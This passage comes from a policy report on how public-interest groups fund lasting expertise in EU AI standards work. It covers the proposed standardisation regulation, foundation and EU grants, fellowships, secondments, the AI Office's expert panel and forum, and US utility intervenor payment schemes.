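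The model's strength is that it has lasted. ANEC has existed since 1995, and it followed the quality management standard from the beginning until the standard took legal effect. Few foundation projects run that long. But the model gives this security only to a closed list of organisations, in amounts the EU set before AI became a large part of their work.

### What the October 2026 proposal would change

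On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 regulation. The proposal is numbered COM(2026) 780, and ministers will discuss it in the Competitiveness Council, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government briefing for its parliament. When the European Commission (2025) announced the revision the year before, it promised a faster and more inclusive system, "especially for SMEs and startups".

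The proposal would strengthen the duty on European and national standards organisations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities take part effectively, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also add rules on transparency and accountability and make standards developed under EU law free to read. The inclusion of national organisations and academics matters most for AI, because the evaluation had found the national level weak and no Annex III body represents academics.

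Requiring standards organisations to invite people does not fund those people's participation, though. A university researcher who gains a clearer right to a seat still needs someone to pay for the same 260 hours a year, plus about 20 for the national committee.

The proposal would also set firmer deadlines, which the Commission expects to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. At the earlier estimate of €20,000 a year, that would save a group €40,000 per standard if the yearly workload stayed the same, but it would also leave less time to object. In urgent or highly specialised cases, other organisations could contribute to the technical work, and companies could rely on interim documents until the full standard was ready. A small group would have to learn each new venue's members and procedures. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects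 open-source communities to benefit significantly from these changes. Her organisation, OpenForum Europe, promotes open technology.

The small-business bodies SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation responded within two days in a press release, published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They welcomed the proposal for broadly keeping the current framework for inclusion, but worried that it seems to limit the role of their representatives to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. They asked the EU to keep paying for "Annex II" organisations, apparently the proposal's new name for the Annex III bodies, and for experts in both European and international work. In December, the three groups' longer statement, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), again called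 for stronger representation.

If the small firms have read the text correctly, the limit would also hurt consumers and workers. JTC 21 worked for 23 months before the Commission requested any AI standards. Under a strict reading, the funded bodies would have had no EU funding to take part in that period, when the committee was deciding how to divide up the subject. The limit could also exclude ISO and IEC's international AI projects, which the Commission did not request but which CEN and CENELEC can later adopt.

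The three groups also fear that free access to standards will cost the system money, and that the EU will cover the cost by cutting support for their experts. National standards bodies earn money by selling standards, and one that loses this income might raise the fees for sitting on its committees. Charities would then pay more to take part, even though they no longer had to buy the standards.

Before the proposal appeared, the consumer body ANEC asked for stable EU funding, and for legislators, not standards committees, to settle questions of fundamental rights. The environmental body ECOS had also already argued, in *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), that civil society still faced barriers even though the law recognised its value. In a separate paper, ECOS asked for stable funding and for alternatives to traditional voting that would offset civil society's limited representation.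 The stronger duties on participation meet some of these demands. The funding demand remains open, since small-business groups still felt they had to ask for their funding to continue after reading the proposal.

Parliament and the member states can still change all of this. The 2012 regulation took almost 17 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the new one would be adopted around March 2028, three months after the AI rules for hiring tools take effect.

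## Can foundations and project grants pay for expertise over several years?

Foundations and project grants can pay for expertise over several years, but usually through successive grants of two years or less each, and a specialist's job is at risk each time one ends. ANEC, the European consumer body, has won successive grants of this kind since 2021. None of them lasted as long as the 41 months that the first AI Act standard took to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

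### ANEC's string of grants

ANEC's EU operating grant has to cover every sector, so ANEC turned to foundations to fund extra work on AI. The first money came from the European AI & Society Fund (then called the European AI Fund), a pool financed by several foundations. Its first open call gave 16 groups, including ANEC, a total of €1.55 million for 12 to 18 months, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*.

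Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, then financed a joint project by ANEC and BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, from 2022 to 2024. BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence* says the project aimed to improve civil society's part in AI standards. The money paid for a legal study by Hans-W. Micklitz, *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (2023). ANEC also published a guide to four ways of joining the work, which warns that drafting takes a lot of time and that many groups will have to hire an outside expert. The guide helps newcomers get started, but they have to fund their continued participation themselves.

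The Fund's next grant, €105,120 to ANEC, paid for people in the committee. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024), ANEC promised that its AI expert would work in two of JTC 21's working groups and two task groups, and that it would recruit a second expert for the new group on cybersecurity. The grant ran from July 2024 to December 2025, so it provided about €70,000 a year, enough for a little over half a post at the €125,000 assumed earlier.

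In February 2025 ANEC also used Fund money to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain but not France. It was meant to prepare them for the national committees that shadow JTC 21, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC launches AI Taskforce*. National committees cast the votes, and the Commission's own evaluation had found civil society weak there. The experts' time costs little compared with a seat in a working group. If each spent 20 hours a year on a national committee, they would work 180 hours in total, worth about €10,000.

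The task force met in Brussels for training in April 2025, when ETUC expected the draft standards to go out for public enquiry one after another over the summer. In early October, ANEC trained other civil society groups as part of a project that included a fundamental-rights checklist for commenting on the drafts. But the first enquiry did not open until 30 October, when ANEC had two months of funding left.

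The Fund then renewed the grant, at €118,800 for two years. That is 15% less per year than before.

| Money for ANEC's AI work | Period | Where the standards stood at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's first grant | from 2021, for 12 to 18 months | At or before the Commission's request |
| Stiftung Mercator, with BEUC | 2022 to 2024 | In drafting, before the first deadline |
| Fund's 2024 grant | July 2024 to December 2025 | First draft two months into its enquiry |
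| Fund's 2026 grant | 2026 and 2027 | Rules for hiring tools just starting, last high-risk rules eight months away |

Overlapping support from Mercator and the Fund seems to have spared ANEC a long break. The two were not fully separate, though, since Mercator was also one of the foundations behind the Fund. The EU programme behind ANEC's operating grant ends in December 2027, the same month as the current Fund grant, so ANEC will have to replace or renew both at once.

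### Whom the Fund keeps and whom it drops

The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Individual grants are modest. A 2022 call offered between €50,000 and €250,000 over two years, according to DevelopmentAid's *European AI & Society Fund*. The 14 organisations whose grants the Fund renewed for 2026 and 2027 share €1.8 million, an average of about €64,000 a year each, or half the cost of a specialist.

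Funding for half of a specialist's time can still matter to a small group. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights organisation, used a grant from the Fund to hire its first full-time employee in 2023, for two years. Algorithm Audit hired extra staff and later led work on a Dutch technical agreement.

New applicants are unlikely to win funding. The European AI & Society Fund accepted 14 of 143 proposals in 2022 and 7 of 159 in 2023, according to its *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call*. In 2025 it made 15 awards from 325 proposals for work on holding AI users to account. These calls had different aims, so the fall in the acceptance rate from about 10% to under 5% is only a rough sign of growing demand.

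Existing grantees do better, but they can't count on having their grants renewed. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, 24 grantees sent in proposals and ten lost their support. The 14 winners do not include Health Action International, which works on health policy and had planned to spend part of its previous €114,990 grant on participating in the Dutch standards body. That grant ended in December 2025, two months into the first enquiry, just as the drafts became public. The organisation may have found other money for its seat.

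The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) collected accounts from the first group of grantees. Its best example on standards comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had hired a technology fellow. The council pointed out technical errors in the Commission's request for AI standards, and the Commission addressed them. According to the Fund, no other organisation had raised these errors, which could have let companies use the wrong measures of performance. For example, if one benefit claim in 100 is fraudulent, a tool that never flags anybody is 99% accurate even though it catches no fraud.

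This example is convincing because one specialist found a specific mistake early and officials changed the text. Other successes in the report are harder to credit to the grants. For example, the report lists the European Parliament's votes against facial recognition and predictive policing, but many others had also campaigned for those votes, and at the time they were only Parliament's position in the negotiations.

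The grantees were also writing to a funder that would later decide whether to renew their support. A few months earlier, the Fund had surveyed them confidentially because they feared that discussing their finances openly would hurt their chances of getting grants. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), many said they would have to sharply reduce or stop their AI work without further funding. Some were offering staff "short-term, borderline precarious contracts", and the grantees' main request was for core funding over several years.

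The survey also found that grantees relied heavily on three foundations: Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Grantees worried about strategy reviews at some of their funders. That summer Open Society told its partners that it would end much of its work inside the EU.

### Small payments to individual experts

StandICT.eu, an EU-financed programme, pays individuals rather than organisations. It reports that between 2023 and 2025 it received 961 applications for work on digital standards and funded 342 of them, for €2.92 million in total. Of the funded applications, 66 were on AI. The average award was about €8,550, and 84% of awards lasted six months.

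The current edition of StandICT.eu pays up to €10,000 for nine months or €5,000 for three, with a limit of €50,000 per person over three years (*Open Calls fellowship programme*). The previous edition capped pay at €450 a day, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. At that rate, €10,000 covers 22 days. Following one standard for nine months takes about 26 days on the earlier estimate, plus travel, so a single award comes fairly close to covering it.

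Funding becomes a problem when a nine-month award ends. Four awards in a row would cover three years but pay at most €40,000, against an estimated cost of €60,000. The expert would have to win all four, and each application takes unpaid time. Still, about half of those who won awards in the programme's spring 2026 round had received one before.

That round singled out JTC 21 and the high-risk standards. It funded 78 people, 34 of them for AI, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2*. Small firms and IT consultancies took 55% of the awards, academics and researchers 23%, and associations 1%, or one person. StandICT is therefore a good way to bring more European experts into standards work, but it does little to change the balance between those with a commercial stake and those without.

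### Why academics find it hard to stay

Academics won 99 of the 342 awards in the earlier edition, so many of them are willing to do the work. But a few thousand euros does not replace a salary, and universities mostly hire and promote on publications, research grants and teaching. Committee work yields few publications, and JTC 21's confidentiality rules make it hard for an academic to write an article about a clause on bias after two years of arguing over it.

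Contracts also often end too soon. German law generally limits fixed-term academic employment to six years after a doctorate. Someone who took a first postdoctoral job in June 2021, when JTC 21 began, would reach that limit in June 2027, six months before the rules for hiring tools start. Moving to another university might mean a new employer with no interest in standards. The work is also tiring, and in March 2025 JTC 21 published a policy paper with advice on managing stress from heavy workloads.

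Some official schemes give credit for standards work. In 2023 the European Commission encouraged universities to recognise it in researchers' careers, but its recommendation is not binding. Britain's 2021 national research assessment based a quarter of each result on effects outside academia, which can include a change to a standard. The assessment rewards universities for the effects of their research rather than individuals for taking part in standards work, and a standard still in draft after five years has not yet had an effect.

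### The larger money for AI safety

Groups that worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, some of which worked on the general-purpose code, can draw on much larger donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, a US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its call for work on AI governance typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, which can cover general running costs (*Request for Proposals*). The upper figure is more than ANEC's average EU grant for all sectors. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a safety research group that runs on a $36 million grant (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That grant is more than twice the total the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020.

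These grants are larger, but they usually last no longer than the Fund's. A group with $2 million a year can at least build reserves and survive losing one expert.

This money is vulnerable because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two leading donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are heavily exposed. He asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One mentioned a model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be less useful afterward. That may be true of research on future systems, but someone following the bias standard would still need funding, because employers would still be using hiring tools.

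Critics also worry that a few donors decide which dangers get experts. The four risks that the final code singles out are close to the concerns of safety donors, and discrimination is not among them. The same circle of donors now funds more than research. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports on its spending in US elections, and *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) covers a nonprofit close to the safety movement that is funding coverage of AI. An official who hears the same warning from a researcher, a campaigner and a newspaper may not realise that they have similar funders.

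Donors can reply that they paid for work on dangers that governments had neglected, and that companies spend far more on the other side. General support also leaves grantees free to choose their subjects. The code is weak evidence against donors, because the chairs gave other reasons for their shorter list. The worry about concentration still seems fair, and it applies to rights groups too, because they rely on Open Society.

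### Money from AI companies

Rights groups in Europe mostly avoid company money. Only one of the Fund's grantees reported accepting corporate donations in 2023, though several did paid consultancy. Other groups accept company money and disclose it. Google's charitable arm funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Montreal research centre on making AI rules and standards fit together. The report names its funder near the front, and its authors declare no conflicts of interest. Two of the ten members of its advisory group work for Microsoft. Readers can take all this into account, but they can't tell from the disclosures whether a different funder would have wanted a report on a different question.

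Disclosing a funder late does more damage than disclosing it at the start. In January 2025 the research institute Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems for testing models. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. People who cite a test in a rulemaking have the same reason as those mathematicians to want to know who paid for it.

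Demands for disclosure can also be used against public-interest groups. Later in 2025 OpenAI, then in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and asked about their funders. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. For an organisation with two or three employees, answering a subpoena could use up the time set aside for commenting on a draft.

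The EU's Transparency Register requires non-commercial organisations to name any funder that provides more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. Civil society organisations had to be on the register to join the work on the general-purpose AI code, but academics did not, so a professor whose laboratory relied on company money could take part without registering.

Refusing company money is also becoming harder to define. Anthropic, which went public in autumn 2026, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A group that turns down a cheque from Anthropic might then receive the same wealth through a foundation. A policy that bars only corporate donations would allow this, and many groups will have to decide whether to accept such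 money.

### Less money since 2025

Signs since 2025 suggest that funding is tightening, though they don't measure the change. The United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes in 2025, which left many rights organisations around the world looking for new donors. In Europe, the Network of European Foundations' *State of Play of NEF Collaboratives* (2025) described pressure to cut money for civil society and called EU funds one of its few reliable lifelines. Those funds also came under attack that year, in the dispute over EU grants to environmental groups.

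The European AI & Society Fund's new grants fell by almost a third, from €3.5 million in 2024 (*Our impact in 2024*) to €2.4 million in 2025 (*5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, 2026). But two-year grants bunch together in some years, and the Fund has since reported raising €10 million in 18 months, so its income seems to have held up better than the fall in grants suggests.

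Foundations don't claim they can fill the gap. The Fund and its sister fund Civitates, which supports democracy and technology groups, want the EU's next seven-year budget to include flexible, long-term money for civil society's technical skills. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* gives as the reason that few European foundations fund this kind of work.

### Do longer grants work better?

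Almost everyone who receives grants says that longer grants with fewer restrictions work better. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), which studies the funding of disinformation, argues that short grant cycles stop organisations from building lasting expertise. The European AI & Society Fund makes the same case for unrestricted money, which groups can spend as they choose. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, as do the grantees.

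Independent evidence is thin. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US research organisation, spent three years following nonprofits that had received large unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, and most reported stronger finances. But Scott chose organisations she already thought well run, and because her gifts were also much larger than ordinary grants, the study can't separate the effect of their size from the effect of the lack of restrictions.

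A simple calculation is a better argument for longer grants. The Fund renewed 14 of 24 grants, or 58%. Suppose a group has a 58% chance at every renewal, has no other funder, and wants to keep one specialist for the 86 months from JTC 21's first day to the start of the last high-risk rules.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 2% |
| 18 months | 4 | 12% |
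| 2 years | 3 | 20% |
| 4 years | 1 | 58% |

Real groups do better than this, because good ones are more likely to win renewals and most have more than one funder. ANEC has won at least two renewals from the Fund. Even so, specialists have to decide every year or two whether to wait for the renewal decision or take another job, and the best specialists will have offers.

A group with unrestricted money can move its staff to whichever draft is open. This gives unrestricted money the same advantage over project grants that an EU operating grant has over an action grant. Only eight of the 14 organisations whose grants the Fund renewed can receive them as unrestricted money.

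Short project grants let a funder try out newcomers, drop work that isn't making progress, and spread money more widely. The €1.8 million that supports 14 groups for two years would support only seven for four years at the same rate. For standards work, funding seven groups for longer is probably better, since a specialist who leaves halfway takes knowledge of earlier compromises with them. But it would mean turning away seven more groups in a field where most applicants already get nothing.

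## Do secondments and fellowships build expertise that lasts?

Secondments and fellowships build lasting expertise in government, but there is little sign that they do the same for public-interest groups. A secondee works temporarily in another organisation while remaining employed by their own. A fellow is usually chosen and paid by a sponsor, and may have no old job to return to. Either can give a public body a specialist it could not otherwise hire. But a consumer group that lends its only AI expert to a ministry has no expert left to fill its own committee seat.

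The terms depend on where the person goes.

| | Experts placed in government | Officials or company staff placed in public-interest groups or universities | Outside experts on official panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Home employer, sponsor or host | Usually the home employer | Own employer, with official fees for some tasks |
| Who directs the work | Host | Host | Experts act in a personal capacity |
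| Main conflict rule | The Commission bars company staff; US law bars work that affects the home employer's finances | No common rule | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declaration of interests |

### National experts in Brussels

The Commission borrows specialists mainly as "seconded national experts". They stay for six months to four years, or up to six years in exceptional cases, while their home employers continue to pay their salaries, according to the European Commission's *SNE Privacy Statement*. Experts in posts "with allowances" also get a daily living allowance. The European Environment Agency's *National expert allowances 2025* (2025), which follows the Commission's rules, puts the Brussels rate at €173.30, or about €63,000 over a full year. An expert from Athens, more than 2,000 km away, would also get nearly €12,000 a year for travel. If that expert earned €100,000,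 the total cost would be about €175,000, of which the home employer would pay the €100,000 salary and the Commission the rest.

Few public-interest groups can second staff to the European Commission, even if they can afford to. Under the Commission's decision on these posts, experts must come from a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can make exceptions case by case, but only for other public-sector employers and for independent universities or research organisations that do not distribute profits. The rule protects the Commission from private interests, for example by stopping an AI company from lending an engineer to the office that supervises it. It also appears to exclude ANEC, ETUC and most digital-rights groups, which are neither public bodies nor research organisations.

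The posts on offer are often much shorter than the maximum. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024) offered an initial year in the AI Office. Another Commission notice, in 2025, offered two years in a unit of the same directorate. The Commission advertised that post again in December 2025 and moved the start from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, perhaps because nobody suitable had applied. Even a four-year secondment would cover little more than half of the 86 months from JTC 21's first day to the last high-risk rules.

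Borrowing staff helps the AI Office get around its own pay scales. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Its recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

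The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes plans for about 40 contract jobs in the office's enforcement team during 2027, if the budget allows. Contract staff work for the Commission, so their knowledge should stay there longer than a secondee's, although EU staff rules generally cap such contracts at six years. These jobs may well attract the specialists whom public-interest groups employ on two-year grants.

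Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also drawn on universities. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director of the institute's forerunner in 2023 and kept his university post. Other senior staff left Google DeepMind or OpenAI to join, which avoids the conflict of interest that would arise if a developer paid the people testing its models. There seems to be no published evaluation of how many of the institute's staff later return to universities or move to companies.

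### Fellowships in Washington

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with states, universities and certain nonprofits, usually for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The two organisations negotiate who pays. Staff who join an agency this way generally may not work on matters that affect their home employer's finances.

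The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the largest fellowship scheme for scientists and has placed them in government since 1973. According to its *Program History*, the 2024–25 class had 281 fellows on year-long assignments, and 4,645 people had been through the programme. The host agency sometimes pays. An AAAS report on its fellows at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, describes a contract that began in September 2018 with a base period of one year. It ran for 41 months only because the agency took up an option year and then extended it twice.

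TechCongress, a smaller nonprofit, pays technologists to work in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, does the same for AI and biotechnology specialists and also places them in federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the 2027 terms. A mid-level fellow gets $130,000, plus $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for training and up to $3,000 for moving, so the first year costs Horizon about $153,000. The host supervises and directs the work. The placement lasts a year and may be renewed once.

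Fellowships can take many months to place people. Applications for Horizon's 2027 class closed in August 2026, and most fellows will start the following summer, after three months of part-time training and two months of matching with hosts. An office that needs help with a particular draft can't wait that long, although Horizon also runs a faster scheme for people with government experience.

### Where fellows go afterwards

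The best evidence comes from *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), which followed 2,141 applicants to four US public-service fellowships and compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began.

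The comparison with finalists matters because many of these people would have gone into government anyway. In fact, 57% of the finalists who did not become fellows worked there at some point in the following years. Selection panels may also have picked the people most determined to stay. One of the four schemes, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, put people straight into federal jobs, so its fellows only had to stay in them. None of the four specialised in AI.

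Linos and colleagues also found that finalists were 6 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in private companies and 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting. So the fellowships seem to have drawn people away from industry. This may not hold for AI specialists, who can earn many times a government salary elsewhere.

Figures from the schemes and their supporters look better but have no comparison group. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in "policy and government", a phrase that could include think tanks. Supporters of the Presidential Management Fellows programme wrote in a *Congressional Letter* that 87% of fellows took a government post after their two years. President Trump ordered an end to the programme in February 2025. He could do so without Congress because it had never been written into law. According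 to AAAS (2025), the upheaval in the federal government that year also affected its current and incoming fellows.

None of these figures measure what the lending organisation got back. AAAS reports that 88% of alumni gained lasting professional contacts and 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy. A university could benefit from both when a researcher returns. But if the effect that Linos and colleagues found also applies to people on loan, those who learn most about how rules are made would be more likely to stay in government, and the lender would lose their expertise.

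US law protects the government against this loss. Federal employees who go to a university or nonprofit under the 1970 Act must agree to return to the civil service for as long as they were away. A consumer group could put a similar condition in its agreement with a secondee, but would struggle to enforce it against someone who had found a better-paid job.

### Who chooses the fellows

Horizon's critics worry more about who funds its fellows than about where the fellows go. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The three senators who led on AI legislation with Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in a fourth senator's office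 had come straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the funder's focus on catastrophic risk would push aside harms that AI already causes, such as bias. She also thought licensing advanced AI, then under discussion, would entrench the largest companies.

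Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, that fellows and hosts decide together what to work on, such as auditing AI tools for equity. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

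Neither outlet identified a clause that a fellow had changed to suit a funder. The closest case involves Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill on exports of advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

Hosts direct the work, but that only partly answers the objection. Staff in an office with one AI specialist will probably see AI much as that specialist does, so whoever selects the fellows can influence the office without giving instructions. In an August 2022 document on the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

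Disclosure would help more than a ban. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes the influence as covert, which goes too far for the placements, since Politico found many of them on Horizon's own website. The money was harder to trace, because Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists donors. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He said any returns would go to philanthropy.

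### The scientific panel

The EU's rules for its own outside experts are stricter on this point. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI models. Members may not be employed by or under contract to an AI provider during their term. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission also asked applicants to declare relevant jobs, unpaid posts and research support from the last five years, including fellowships and grants to their institutions. The Commission publishes members' declarations. A researcher on a Horizon-style fellowship could therefore join, but the public could see who funded the fellowship.

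Most of the panel's members work in academia and a few in civil society, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, chairs the panel. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides fees to panel members only for tasks the AI Office requests. Each task can have one paid rapporteur, who leads it, and two paid contributors, so at most 15 of the 60 members would earn fees from five tasks at once. The panel can also warn the AI Office on its own initiative that a model may pose a systemic risk, but the regulation provides no fee for this. This gap is odd because the panel's independence matters most in these warnings.

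Panel members sit for two years, which the Commission can renew, and they cannot send a colleague in their place. If a member from a rights group leaves, the Commission picks the replacement, so the group may lose its only link to the panel. Members must keep what they learn confidential, so they can bring back a better understanding of how officials think but not the details of a case.

### The advisory forum

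The advisory forum, appointed on the same day, is larger and more open to organisations. It has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. Participation is unpaid, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025).

The Commission must consult the forum when preparing requests for new standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Until now, only the Annex III organisations could count on such early notice. CEN and CENELEC, which receive the requests, are permanent members of the forum.

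Only 36 of the forum's 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profit, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a civil-liberties group with its own seat on the forum, treats this fifth as the public-interest share. The true share may be slightly lower, because some trade associations are also non-profit, or slightly higher, because some academics have no commercial stake. The selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the forum did not exist while Parliament and Council were negotiating the Omnibus.

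A modest commitment might be two plenary days a year with a day's preparation for each, three hours a month for subgroup meetings and preparation, and two written contributions of two days each. That comes to 100 hours a year, or nearly €6,000 at the salary assumed earlier. This is 9% of the average renewed grant from the European AI & Society Fund, about €64,000 a year, so for a group with such a grant, the fund would in effect be paying for advice to the Commission.

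### Placements in public-interest groups

Hardly any officials or company staff seem to go on secondment to civil society groups that work on AI standards or codes. Fellowships come a little closer to this kind of placement. Horizon has placed people at think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2015 the Ford Foundation and Mozilla began placing technologists in rights groups, including Amnesty International, for ten-month terms, though not to follow a standards committee. In JTC 21, the nearest equivalent is a national union or consumer organisation lending a staff member's time to ETUC or ANEC.

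There are good reasons for this scarcity. A company has little reason to pay an engineer to help its critics, and the engineer would have to return to an employer whose products they had criticised. The EU's consumer, environmental and social bodies must also be independent of industry to qualify for their grants, and a specialist on a company's payroll would make that independence hard to defend. Officials on loan would raise fewer doubts about funding, but they could hardly lobby their own ministry to vote against a draft. Universities are the most promising lenders because they have the technical knowledge and usually no product to protect.

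### Keeping a seat for five years

Suppose a university or foundation supplied a group with full-time secondees throughout a five-year process, and each newcomer needed three months to join the committee and learn the drafts.

| Length of each placement | People needed | Months spent learning | Months of full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 years | 3 | 9 | 51 |
| 5 years | 1 | 3 | 57 |

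The table makes short placements look better than they are, because three months of reading doesn't recover the reasons behind old compromises. The group could have each secondee overlap with the next for three months. With one-year placements, that would mean four overlaps, adding 12 months of work and about €100,000 in salary.

Most of this work also doesn't need full-time placements. Following one standard takes about 35 working days a year, less than one day a week. A university could lend a lecturer to ANEC or a digital-rights group for one day a week over five years, at about €20,000 a year in salary. The lecturer would keep a permanent job, the committee would work with the same person throughout, and the group would not have to give up its own expert. The university would have to count that day toward the lecturer's workload instead of adding it to a full teaching load.

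A group with a permanent specialist could still use secondments for short periods of technical work, such as bringing in a cybersecurity researcher for the two months of a public enquiry. Without that specialist, the group would have nobody to brief the researcher, or to notice a year later that the committee had quietly dropped a clause won during the secondment.

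## How do utility regulators pay intervenors, and does it work?

Thirteen US states have active programmes that pay intervenors, the people and groups that a utility regulator admits as parties to a case. Some states reimburse a group's costs after the case and others approve a grant before the work starts, but in most, utility customers ultimately pay. The money can keep experts employed for years if their organisation works on many cases at once. A small group with a single long case does much worse, because it may wait more than four years for its money.

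### Why it started with utilities

An electricity or water company often has no competitor in its area, so a state commission sets its prices. When the company asks for an increase, the commission holds a proceeding much like a trial, with expert witnesses and cross-examination, and must decide on the evidence the parties present. The company can afford to present a lot of evidence because it recovers the cost through its prices. A household might save a few dollars a month by winning, so, as Olson would predict, no household hires an expert.

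Most states also have a public office that represents customers. California's had 137 authorised posts in 2012, but its acting director said that intervenors added their own expertise and perspectives. The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), also argued in its *Interim Opinion Revising the Intervenor Compensation Program and Inviting Legislative Amendment Proposals* (1998) that customers who can't switch supplier have only the commission to protect them, so it needs good information from many sides.

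*Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) traces the Californian programme to a 1978 federal law that encouraged states to pay intervenors in some electricity cases. The CPUC adopted its first rules in 1980 and soon widened them, and the legislature wrote them into law in 1984. The commission also tried a cheaper method, letting The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group founded in 1973, use spare space in the energy company PG&E's billing envelopes to ask customers for donations. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the company's right to free speech.

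### A claim in California, step by step

California's programme is the largest, at $10 million to $15 million a year, according to *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (2021), which the consultancy FTI prepared for NARUC, the regulators' national association.

A group first files a notice of intent, normally within 30 days of the first procedural conference, with a work plan and a cost estimate. It must also show "significant financial hardship". An individual must disclose personal finances, but an organisation only has to show that each member's stake is small compared with the cost of taking part. In one 2010 case, a group did this by comparing an average household's bill with the roughly $150,000 it expected to spend. A former programme coordinator said the commission had deliberately made this test easy to meet, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public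 Utilities Commission* (2013).

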